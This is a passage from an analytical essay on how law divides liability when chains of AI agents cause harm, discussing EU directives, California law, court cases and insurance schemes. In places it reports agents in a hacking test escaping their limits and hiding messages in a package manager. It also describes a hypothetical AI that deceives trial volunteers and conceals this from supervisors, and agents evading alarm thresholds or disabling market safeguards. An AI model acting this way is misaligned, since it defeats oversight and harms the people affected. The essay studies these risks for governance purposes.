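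The prospect of regulation probably mattered too. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI in September, Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. The first pauses came earlier, so they were not a response to it, but OpenAI's lawyers would probably have expected an investigation by then.

Concern about the risk itself is the hardest motive to demonstrate, because a company worried only about its image would also claim to be concerned. The best evidence for it came later. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI acted on its own results before the model had reached the public, but it may have been thinking of the headlines that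 another escape would produce. After a public incident, all these motives favour a pause, so the pauses alone cannot show which was strongest.

The pauses are also poor evidence about shared responsibility, because each company's own models had done the damage and neither company could blame a tool provider or a customer who had switched off an approval step. They do suggest that a developer can take expensive precautions without a court order when everyone knows whose system did the damage.

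When nobody knows whose agent failed, concern for reputation may instead discourage the developer from disclosing it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) attributes the scarcity of public reports about failed agents to companies' fears for their reputations. The developer in the hospital case might look through its records a week after the shortage and find that its model had guessed "vials". By then, the newspapers would be blaming the hospital, and the developer would have little to gain by correcting them.

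## How the law divides liability along the chain

An injured patient needs a defendant who can pay and a claim she can prove, and the hospital group needs the same if it wants its money back. Legislators have three main ways to help them. They can name one liable party in advance, make every contributor liable to the victim, or give each role in the chain its own duties and penalise whoever neglects them. The European Union has considered the first and enacted the other two. American courts mostly apply older doctrines, which California has adjusted slightly and some members of Congress want to adjust further.

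### Naming one party in advance

In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini (2025) recommends making a single operator strictly liable to the victim for harm caused by a high-risk AI system. He published it after the European Commission announced it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. He seeks legal certainty, efficiency and the same rules in every member state.

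Naming one liable company in advance is attractive when failures are hard to trace. A patient would know whom to sue without finding out which agent or tool had gone wrong. The company would know it was liable, and could set its prices and buy insurance accordingly. Britain already does something similar for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer compensates people injured while the car is driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

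The main objection to making one party solely liable is that everyone else can take less care. In the earlier example, each of the four separate precautions costs $150,000 and prevents an average of $400,000 in harm. Suppose the law makes the hospital group alone liable for the full $10 million.

| Who takes care | Expected harm | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $1.8 million | $0 | $1.8 million |
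| Hospital group only | $1.4 million | $150,000 | $1.55 million |
| Everyone except the developer | $600,000 | $450,000 | $1.05 million |
| All four parties | $200,000 | $600,000 | $800,000 |

The hospital group now bears the whole loss, so it takes its own precaution. The other three owe nothing, so they take no precautions, which leaves the total at $1.55 million. That is almost twice the best result, but still better than strict liability with equal shares, under which nobody took precautions.

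The hospital group could improve on this by paying the others to take more precautions, because each further precaution would save it $400,000. It could probably reach such an agreement with the tool provider and the orchestrator's supplier, but an agreement is much less likely with a developer that sells the same model to thousands of customers. The objection is therefore strongest for parties that the named company cannot bargain with.

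A right to recover money from careless suppliers would give them another reason to take care. The hospital group would still have to trace the failure to prove what each supplier did, but it would have lawyers and some of the logs, and the patient would already have her money.

Some lawyers also think it unfair to put the whole burden on one party. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that this makes the party liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. The paper, which is mainly about duties to regulators, would keep the user of a system primarily responsible but also hold suppliers responsible according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. The hospital group could object to paying for a guess by a model it could not inspect, although a party can be liable without being to blame.

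### Making every contributor liable to the victim

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which replaces a 1985 directive, lets an injured person sue any of several companies. It applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so the victim has to prove a defect, damage and the causal link between them, but not carelessness. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, whether it keeps learning after release, and how connected products may affect it.

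Lawyers long disagreed about whether software was a product under the 1985 rules. Article 4 of the new directive explicitly includes software, and the recitals (the explanatory notes at the start) extend the definition to software that customers use over the internet. A developer of an AI system therefore counts as a manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for its defects.

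According to the recitals, information is not a product either. The tool provider in the hospital case might argue that "500" was information, like a mistake in an e-book. A patient could reply that the fault lay in the software, which left the unit out of every answer. Her argument seems stronger, but no court has yet decided a case like this under the new directive.

Under Article 8, the manufacturer of the whole product is liable. The manufacturer of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective and the main manufacturer controlled its integration. A digital service can be a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU, which matters because many developers are American.

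"Control" is hard to apply when an orchestrator chooses its tools at run time. A manufacturer has control if it authorises a component or consents to it, but under the recitals, merely making a connection technically possible is not consent. A supplier that checks tools and publishes an approved list has probably consented to the tools on it. A supplier that lets its orchestrator call any tool in a public directory may not have consented to any of them, so the rule could reward the less careful company. That company might still be liable if its own software was defective, for example because it accepted quantities without units. The tool provider could also be liable as the maker of a separate product.

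The hospital group might also be a manufacturer, since Article 4 includes companies that develop a product for their own use. A patient could argue that the group had made a product if it had assembled the purchasing system from a model, an orchestrator and several tools, but it would be only a customer if it had bought a finished system.

Under Article 12, companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. Under Article 13, a company owes no less because someone else also contributed to the harm. A patient with a good claim against the developer could therefore recover her whole loss from it, even though the hospital group had switched off the approval step. The developer could then seek contributions from the other liable companies under national law.

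Two provisions protect component makers. Under Article 11, a component maker can avoid liability if the defect came from the design of the larger product or from its manufacturer's instructions. Under Article 12, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree by contract not to recover money from that company. This encourages small firms to supply software, but if the tool provider had such an agreement, the manufacturer could not make it pay for the harm caused by its missing unit.

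The rules on evidence deal more directly with the problem of many hands. Under Article 9, a victim who has made her claim plausible can ask the court to order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Courts must keep the disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets. The duty to disclose covers only defendants, so a victim has a reason to sue every company that may hold a useful log.

Article 10 then requires courts to presume some of what the victim would otherwise have to prove. They must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose its evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. They must presume the causal link if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect. They must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult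 to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

A patient who had to work through logs from four companies would have a good argument for the last presumption. She may get less help if a company kept no log, because a company only has to disclose evidence it has. Companies could therefore still have an incentive to keep poor records, the same incentive that weakened the negligence rule.

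Under the directive, individuals can claim only for injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and lost private data. Companies cannot claim, so the hospital group could not recover the cost of its emergency purchases.

The directive leaves much to national law, including how liable companies divide the compensation between them and whether victims can claim for pain and suffering. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. A tool that went on sale in 2025 remains under the old rules unless somebody has substantially modified it since.

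This approach works best when the victim cannot tell which company caused the harm and some of the companies have no money. The main objection is that it does little to identify who should have prevented the harm. As in the landfill example, companies that share strict liability each have too little reason to take care, and the victim will usually pursue the richest of them, which may have contributed least.

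### Giving each role its own duties

The EU's AI Act starts from each party's duties. Gardhouse and colleagues describe three roles. Model providers supply general-purpose models, system providers supply AI applications, and deployers use those applications. In the hospital case, the developer is a model provider, the orchestrator's supplier is probably a system provider, and the hospital group is a deployer.

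The case for this approach is that everyone knows their job before anything goes wrong. When any one of several precautions would be enough, making one party responsible keeps the parties from waiting for each other. A regulator can also act before an accident happens. Under Article 15, the provider of a high-risk system must make it as resilient as possible to errors that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. A missing unit seems to be such an error. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's standards of accuracy and consistency suit agents badly, because many tasks, such as allocating scarce housing assistance, have no single correct answer. That objection doesn't apply to ordering enough boxes of a medicine, which does have a correct answer.

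But most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if its intended use falls within one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Buying medicines does not obviously fall within any of them. Draft guidelines from the Commission in May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. An orchestrator that its supplier sells for any purpose might therefore be high-risk even if this hospital group uses it only for purchasing. These duties will not apply to some systems before 2 December 2027, or to others before 2 August 2028.

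Under the amended Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes over as its provider. The original provider must then hand over technical documentation, disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes, and allow technical access for testing. It has none of these duties if it had "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system in that way, so careful suppliers will presumably include that statement in every manual.

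The main gap concerns third-party tools. The supplier of an ordinary stock database is not a model provider, a system provider or a deployer. Article 25 does require the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with companies whose tools it integrates, covering the information and access they will supply. That works when someone has chosen the tool in advance, but an orchestrator that finds a tool in a directory may use it before the provider and the supplier have heard of each other. Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, adds that a deployer may not know which agents its system has called. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude more generally that duties based on what providers disclose do not adequately deal with fragmented responsibility.

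Their co-author Noam Kolt had already made liability one of three principles for governing agents in his article *Governing AI Agents*, along with inclusivity and visibility. The 2026 article suggests three criteria for dividing duties, which could also guide the division of liability:

- **Control.** Shifting responsibility to users undermines risk management if they have no practical control over the risk, as has sometimes happened with software in the United States.
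- **Knowledge.** Model providers have more technical expertise, while system providers and deployers know more about how people will use the system. A model provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only with particular tools in a particular workplace.
- **Efficiency.** It is better to fix some risks once, in the model, than to make every customer build the same safeguard.

These criteria point to different parties in the hospital case. The hospital group controlled the approval step, the tool provider knew the units, and the developer could fix the problem most efficiently, because a retrained model would protect every other customer too. It is therefore reasonable to use the criteria to assign several different duties, but they are a poor way to choose one party to pay for everything.

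The AI Act doesn't give victims a right to compensation. A regulator can fine a company for a breach, but victims don't receive the fine. The breach can still help them claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive, which lets courts presume that a product is defective if it doesn't meet a mandatory safety requirement.

### Whom the hospital and its patients could sue

Suppose $6 million of the loss came from injuries to patients, and the hospital group lost the other $4 million on emergency purchases and postponed operations. For the first approach, suppose also that the law names the hospital group.

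| Approach | Whom a patient could sue | What she must prove | Who bears the $6 million in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named party | The hospital group | That the purchasing system caused her injury | The hospital group, unless it can recover money from a supplier |
| Every contributor | Any maker of a defective product or component | A defect, her injury and the link between them, with help from presumptions | The liable companies, in shares that depend on national law and contracts |
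| Duties for each role | Whoever broke a duty, if national law allows a claim | Usually fault, her injury and the link between them | Whoever was at fault, or the patients if nobody was |

Under any of these approaches, a patient would probably sue the hospital group first, because ordinary negligence law already allows it, she knows the group's name, and the group switched off a safety check to save time. The second approach matters most to her if the hospital group cannot pay or if a court decides that it took reasonable care.

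Suppose she and the other patients sue the developer under the Product Liability Directive and recover the full $6 million. If a court finds the other two suppliers liable as well, the developer can claim contributions from them, but it bears the risk that one of them has gone out of business.

The hospital group has much less chance of recovering its own $4 million. If it is the named party, it can claim from others only if the law gives it a right of recourse. Neither the Product Liability Directive nor the AI Act covers its loss. It could sue the developer for breach of contract, but under the capped terms in the earlier example it would get at most about $300,000. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. If the orchestrator found the stock tool by itself,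 the group may have no contract with the tool provider, and courts in England and the United States rarely let a company recover purely financial losses without one.

So the operator is likely to bear most of its own loss under all three approaches. That gives it a strong reason to restore the approval step, but leaves the developer with very little reason to retrain the model for the hospital's sake.

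### What California forbids defendants to argue

Under California's AB 316, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously (*Civil Code section 1714.46*). The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which describes the prohibition as narrow. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the law's author, presents it in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) as a simple rule that will still work as the technology changes.

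The law will probably last because it only removes a defence and does not create a new claim. A patient still has to prove negligence or a defective product, and defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. According to a machine-generated summary from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, defendants can also present evidence of other parties' comparative fault.

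Those remaining arguments matter most when three firms' systems interact. Srinivasan objects that the law does not specify which of the three is barred from blaming the AI, but the wording seems to cover any of them that developed, modified or used it. It is less clear whether a defendant can blame another firm's AI. The orchestrator's supplier could not argue that its own agent acted on its own, but it could argue that the developer's model guessed the unit and that the supplier could not have foreseen this. A court could treat that argument as permissible evidence about causation and foreseeability, or as the forbidden excuse reworded.

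AB 316 also leaves the division of the loss to California's ordinary rules. Defendants who share fault for an injury are usually jointly liable for the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings. For pain and suffering, each owes only a share that matches its fault. Suppose the patients' $6 million consists of $4 million in economic losses and $2 million for pain and suffering, and a jury finds the developer 10% at fault. If none of the other defendants can pay, the developer owes the whole $4 million but only $200,000 for pain and suffering, which leaves the patients $1.8 million short.

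### When agents choose one another

Srinivasan examines three older doctrines that an American court might apply to a chain of agents and finds a problem with each. Some of the problems arise because agents choose one another without human involvement, and some because records are missing.

Under the component-parts doctrine, a company that makes a part for another company's product is usually liable if the part itself was defective, or if the company took a substantial role in fitting the part into the product and this made the product defective. Srinivasan points out that the doctrine assumes a fixed set of parts. If an orchestrator picks an off-the-shelf tool at runtime, a court must decide whether the orchestrator's supplier assembled the product, even though nobody at the supplier selected that tool. It would be reasonable to decide that the supplier did, since it designed the software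 that makes the selection. But courts would first have to treat the system as a product, and American courts still disagree about whether software is one.

Employers are liable for harm that their employees cause in the course of their work, a doctrine that lawyers call *respondeat superior*. According to Srinivasan, treating an AI agent as the employee requires a principal who authorised the agent's actions, and the line of authority breaks when agents delegate to other companies' agents. This seems to be less of an obstacle to holding the operator liable, because an employer can be liable even for a method it did not approve, as long as the employee was doing the job. The hospital group had plainly authorised the system to order medicines. The doctrine is much less useful against the tool provider, which gave the purchasing system no instructions.

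The third doctrine treats several careless parties as joint wrongdoers. Srinivasan thinks a claimant would find it nearly impossible to prove which agent in the chain caused the harm, because most systems do not record what passed between agents. Courts have sometimes helped claimants in this position. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not tell whose shot had hit him. The Supreme Court of California held both liable unless one could prove he had not caused the injury.

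That solution works when every defendant was careless and the only question is whose carelessness caused the damage. In a chain of agents, the claimant often cannot show that anyone was careless. A court would be reluctant to make four companies prove their innocence when perhaps three of them had done nothing wrong.

Srinivasan would require a log of every handoff and an identity for every agent that can be traced to its developer, similar to the proposals for tracing failures. Legislators would also have to decide how to divide liability when agents combine without a person's approval. Srinivasan's options are joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, and a rebuttable presumption that the orchestrating agent's developer is mainly responsible. The presumption resembles Bertolini's approach, except that the developer can rebut it. It would suit the hospital's patients fairly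 well, because the orchestrator's supplier is easy to identify and its software handled every message. But the supplier may be a small company, so the patients could win their case and still collect very little.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026, a US appeals court considered which of two parties had acted when an AI agent used a website. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. A district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon while the case continued.

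The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals cancelled that order on 4 August. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, the judges looked at how the assistant works. The user's own browser communicates with Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots from the browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The court concluded that it is the user who "accesses" Amazon's computers, and that the assistant is a tool, not a person, under the law. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

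McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the ruling is narrow. The judges had to decide only whether Amazon was likely to win, based on the evidence before them. They wrote that they were not creating a new legal regime for agents, and they expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. A patient's claim for an injury would be a tort claim, so the ruling does not protect the developer from it.

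The reasoning may not extend far even under the same law. If a supplier ran an orchestrator on its own servers and the orchestrator called a stock tool directly, the supplier could not say that only its customer's computer had made contact. Companies could therefore change who is legally the actor by moving software from one computer to another, which seems a poor basis for deciding who should pay for an accident. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's article, expects courts to look closely at what each provider does to help its users and, past some undefined line, to treat the provider as the one who acted. He also asks where the ruling leaves the users, because Amazon can still restrict them through its terms of service.

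The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 1 December, a federal judge dismissed part of Amazon's amended lawsuit against Perplexity but allowed its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

### A federal bill on hacking by agents

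On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the same anti-hacking law to the companies behind agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes separate rules for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop either of them.

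The standard for developers appears stricter than Hawley's description of it. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he speaks of companies that design agents recklessly, which usually means ignoring a known risk. The standard's wording, "had reason to know" and "reasonable safeguards," is closer to negligence. The difference would matter after an attack like the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, so it could hardly deny knowing about that ability. The dispute would be over whether its test environment was a reasonable safeguard.

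Hawley expects liability to make developers more careful about how they train their models. The economic models support this expectation when one company is clearly responsible, and the bill's separate duties avoid dividing a single loss into small shares. Those duties would help less in a mixed chain, because a tool provider or an orchestrator's supplier would be covered only if it counted as an operator or developer of the agent that did the hacking.

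Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators have introduced the bill. It had not become law by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would change if it passed. The bill has support from both parties, but its chances look uncertain because President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI.

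The bill would not help the hospital's patients, because nobody hacked anything. They might gain more from Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A patient is a third party because she never bought anything from the developer or agreed to its terms.

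## Whether catastrophic failures are a special case

No court can make a company pay more than it owns. This limit hardly matters for the hospital's $10 million shortage, which a large developer could pay for many times over, but it matters a great deal for failures that could bankrupt everyone involved, such as an attack by AI agents on a national power grid. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on that scale, so nothing has really tested the proposed remedies or the arguments that companies would be careful without them.

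### What a bankrupt company cannot lose

A party is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens the incentive to take care. Someone who owns $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 in liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because he loses everything either way.

Suppose an AI failure would do $100 billion of harm, and a precaution would lower its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution would prevent an average of $100 million in harm. But if the only company responsible has $1 billion in assets, it can lose no more than that, so the precaution is worth only $1 million to the company. It would turn down the precaution at a cost of $2 million, even though the benefit to society would be fifty times the cost.

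That happens even when only one developer is involved. Shavell adds that a judgment-proof company may also take on activities it should avoid. In his example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spends too little on its safety. An AI developer could similarly release a model that it would have held back if it had to pay for all the harm the model might cause. The largest developers are worth far more than $1 billion, so the prospect of a $100 billion loss would deter them more, but the same problem arises if the harm could reach trillions.

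Shavell found that a negligence rule suffers less from this problem than strict liability does, because a company that takes enough care owes nothing. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, uses this point to argue for negligence as the main rule for AI developers. He imagines a company with $5 billion in assets, a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion, and three safety programmes. The table shows the average cost of each choice, including the programme itself, assuming a court always finds the company negligent when it falls short of the required programme.

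| Programme and its cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost to society | Cost to the company under strict liability | Under negligence, if the law requires the advanced programme | Under negligence, if the law requires the comprehensive programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic, $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
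| Advanced, $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives the company a significant incentive to adopt the two better programmes, depending on how closely the court's standard of reasonable care tracks the reductions in risk. On these figures, he is right about the advanced programme. But if the law requires the comprehensive programme, which is best for society, the company does better by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. It would choose the comprehensive programme only if it had more than $30 billion in assets under negligence, or more than $37.5 billion under strict liability. When a company is near insolvency, a court may therefore get more safety by requiring only the advanced programme.

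Shavell's comparison also assumes that care takes effort but not money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money, as most AI safety work does. A company that goes bankrupt would have lost that money anyway, so safety spending effectively costs it slightly less than the amount spent. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that this effect is weaker when harm is less likely, so it probably matters little for a rare catastrophe.

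### What a chain of companies adds

Sharing the loss makes companies less careful about ordinary accidents, but how it affects their efforts to prevent catastrophes depends on how rich the companies are. The table shows what the precaution against the $100 billion failure is worth to three companies under strict liability.

| Company's assets | If it owes the whole $100 billion | If it owes a quarter |
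|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $100 million | $25 million |
| $1 billion | $1 million | $1 million |
| $2 million | $2,000 | $2,000 |

A quarter of the loss is $25 billion, which would bankrupt the two smaller companies just as the full loss would, so dividing it makes no difference to them. The harm in a chain comes from leaving important decisions to smaller companies. A sole developer with $200 billion at stake would be willing to pay $50,000 to check the output of a stock tool, but if a separate company with $2 million runs the tool, it has no financial reason to pay more than $2,000.

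Joint and several liability helps with this, because a rich company that may have to pay its partners' share of the damages has a reason to inspect them. Shavell similarly recommends extending liability to parties that can control the injurer and have assets of their own. A developer that fears this liability might refuse to connect its model to tools from uninsured companies. But such rules can't make companies pay more than they have. A comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* estimates that joint and several liability raises the largest harm that defendants could pay for by less than a factor of ten.

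Responsibility is also harder to prove after a catastrophe. If investigators could trace only one catastrophe in four to the companies behind it, the $1 million precaution would be worth $250,000 to the company with $1 billion. The share may be even lower, since the disaster might destroy the records and bankrupt companies have little reason to help an inquiry.

Safety laws could also fail to cover the danger. Ramakrishnan cites California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to have safety protocols against catastrophic misuse and misbehaviour. California's law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Suppose five companies each train a model below that threshold, each specialised in a different skill, such as finding software flaws, writing code or persuading people. The law would cover none of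 them, even if an orchestrator could combine them into a system as dangerous as a frontier model.

### A general capability that nobody decided to build

Tomašev and colleagues take this possibility much further. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do any task people routinely do. Their patchwork AGI hypothesis is that it may instead first appear as a network of narrower agents that pass each task to whichever agent is best at it. Their reason is largely that a top model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists and software to coordinate them.

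The change could be gradual, or sudden if somebody introduces a better orchestrator. It might also go unnoticed, because developers and regulators mostly test one system at a time. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems in a wide range of subjects that none of their members can solve alone. Some members might be people the agents hire for narrow tasks.

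Responsibility is hard to assign mainly because there may be no single decision to blame. When one company's agent behaves unpredictably, critics can point to the decision to release it. Patchwork AGI might instead emerge from a thousand companies each releasing something harmless on its own. The company that released the new orchestrator would be the obvious one to blame, but Tomašev and colleagues think the network might not need a central orchestrator.

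Nobody has observed a patchwork AGI. The closest event so far is probably the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart organised themselves and divided up the work. But the agents all belonged to one company, which was testing them for hacking ability and so already knew they might be dangerous.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents should work in controlled markets. Each agent would need a registered legal owner, a deposit that it could lose, and insurance with premiums that rise with the risk of its role. An agent that no insurer would cover could not enter. Agents created by other agents would also need a registered owner. Investigators would have to be able to find all the agents responsible for a dangerous capability or a harmful act, not just the last one to act.

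These measures would help with ordinary accidents, but each would work less well in a catastrophe. Registration leads investigators to an owner, who may have no money. A deposit guarantees that some money is available, but a small tool provider could not deposit enough to cover $100 billion. Tomašev and colleagues note that working out which actions led to an outcome is hard even with a single agent, and likely to be much harder with many.

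There might not be an owner to find, either. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They compare it to a ship whose owner hides behind foreign shell companies. Maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the victims, and they suggest that courts could similarly seize an ownerless agent's money or "arrest" its software. This would at least stop the agent, but a seizure can raise only what the agent's assets are worth. An agent with only $50,000 set aside for server bills couldn't compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

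### Whether a network is easier to govern than one model

Tomašev and colleagues also argue that patchwork AGI, as a multi-agent system, may prove "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI, because a regulator could control the visible interactions between agents instead of trying to align a hidden thought process.

This argument has some merit. In the hospital case, a checkpoint between the stock tool and the orchestrator could have rejected any quantity without a unit. If one large model had done the whole job internally, there would have been no message to check. A market could also slow or halt trading between agents when it detects a sudden surge of activity, as stock exchanges do.

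But the claim depends on the agents using channels that somebody watches, and OpenAI's agents did not. According to *Panel* (Keith, 2026), a researcher told a congressional event that the agents had turned a software package manager, a tool for installing programs, into a message board. Tomašev and colleagues would keep their market separate from the open internet, but they concede that agents are valuable largely because they can affect the outside world, and that every channel agents use to do so is a possible way out of the market.

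People must also be able to check what the agents write, which might become impractical at high volumes. Agents could learn to stay just below any limit that triggers an alarm, so Tomašev and colleagues want some of the limits kept secret. A patchwork AGI might even take control of the market's central infrastructure and switch off the safeguards.

Dividing the work also doesn't make the individual models more transparent. A network of ten agents has ten hidden thought processes as well as the messages between them, so it is easier to govern only if the dangerous part of the reasoning appears in the messages. Tomašev and colleagues still require every agent to be safe and aligned before it joins. Their proposal is also for a future market, whereas the agents that companies use today mostly work on the open internet.

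### One insured operator, as in nuclear power

American nuclear law offers a way to compensate victims without tracing every fault. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators of American nuclear plants to carry insurance and caps what they owe for an accident. The insurance also covers a plant's suppliers, so victims can claim without finding out whose part failed. If the damage exceeds one plant's policy, the other operators contribute to a second fund. The public bears most of the risk of harm above the cap.

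A version for AI could improve companies' incentives as well as help victims. Suppose the company with $1 billion had to insure itself for $10 billion, and the law capped its liability at that amount. If the insurer could see whether the company took the precaution and set the premium accordingly, the precaution would be worth $10 million to the company. That is ten times as much as without insurance, but still only a tenth of the precaution's value to society.

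If the insurer couldn't see the precaution, the company would pay the same premium with or without it. The insurance would cover everything the company might owe, so the precaution would save it nothing, and compulsory insurance would make the company less careful than the risk of bankruptcy would. Shavell's example is an insurer that cannot tell how well a utility trains its plant operators. An insurer could easily confirm that a hospital has an approval step, but would find it much harder to judge how thoroughly a developer had tested a model for behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

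Compulsory insurance would also shut out some companies that should take part. If the chance of the $100 billion catastrophe were 0.1% a year, full cover would cost $100 million a year, which most suppliers could not afford, however useful their tools were. For this reason, Shavell's 2005 article concludes that the best requirement may be less than full cover.

AI is hard to insure for other reasons. Keith reports that experts at the same event discussed a scheme based on Price-Anderson, but noted that the technology changes quickly and that different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. An insurer can cover a thousand companies cheaply if only one is likely to have an accident in a given year, but if they all rely on a model with the same flaw, they may all claim at once.

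It is also unclear who the operator would be. A nuclear plant has a licence, a fixed site and one company in charge. The hospital group could act as the operator of its own purchasing system, but a network that agents assemble themselves has no obvious operator.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects the nuclear model for frontier AI. He thinks it makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes, because developers would not bear the risk of harm above the cap. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so developers need to have as much at stake as possible. This is a good objection if a developer or its insurer could pay more than the cap. If neither could, bankruptcy would limit the developer's losses anyway, and removing the cap would change very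 little.

### Making companies pay for near misses

Weil would make companies pay while they are still solvent. When an AI system causes a fairly small harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, he would have courts add punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen.

In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 of them, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion. Divided among the 100 victims, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

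Weil acknowledges that American law is not ready for such awards. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award large multiples of the actual harm. Here the multiple would be 200. Someone would also have to estimate the 0.2%. Weil points out that regulators must make similar estimates, and that a jury would know more than a regulator because it would have seen how the system failed.

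The judgment-proof problem affects his proposal as well. A company with $1 billion could not pay the $2 billion, so Weil would also require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. In this simple version, the company pays only if there is a near miss and someone sues. If only one in ten such projects led to a lawsuit, the company would pay an average of $200 million for a $2 billion risk. A court could multiply the award by ten, but very few companies could pay $20 billion.

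Weil accepts that his plan works poorly if catastrophes are unlikely to come with warnings. A developer might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without making a large one less likely. He would therefore base damages partly on whether measures that would have prevented the small harm would also have reduced the risk of the large one.

Another difficulty is that a near miss might not lead to a lawsuit. The attack on Hugging Face looks like the sort of warning Weil has in mind, but the company's chief executive said he didn't plan to sue. In a chain of suppliers, a court would also have to decide how much each company had added to the risk of a catastrophe. This may be impossible for patchwork AGI, because a court might learn little from a small accident involving two agents about what a thousand could do together.

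### Rules and audits before any harm

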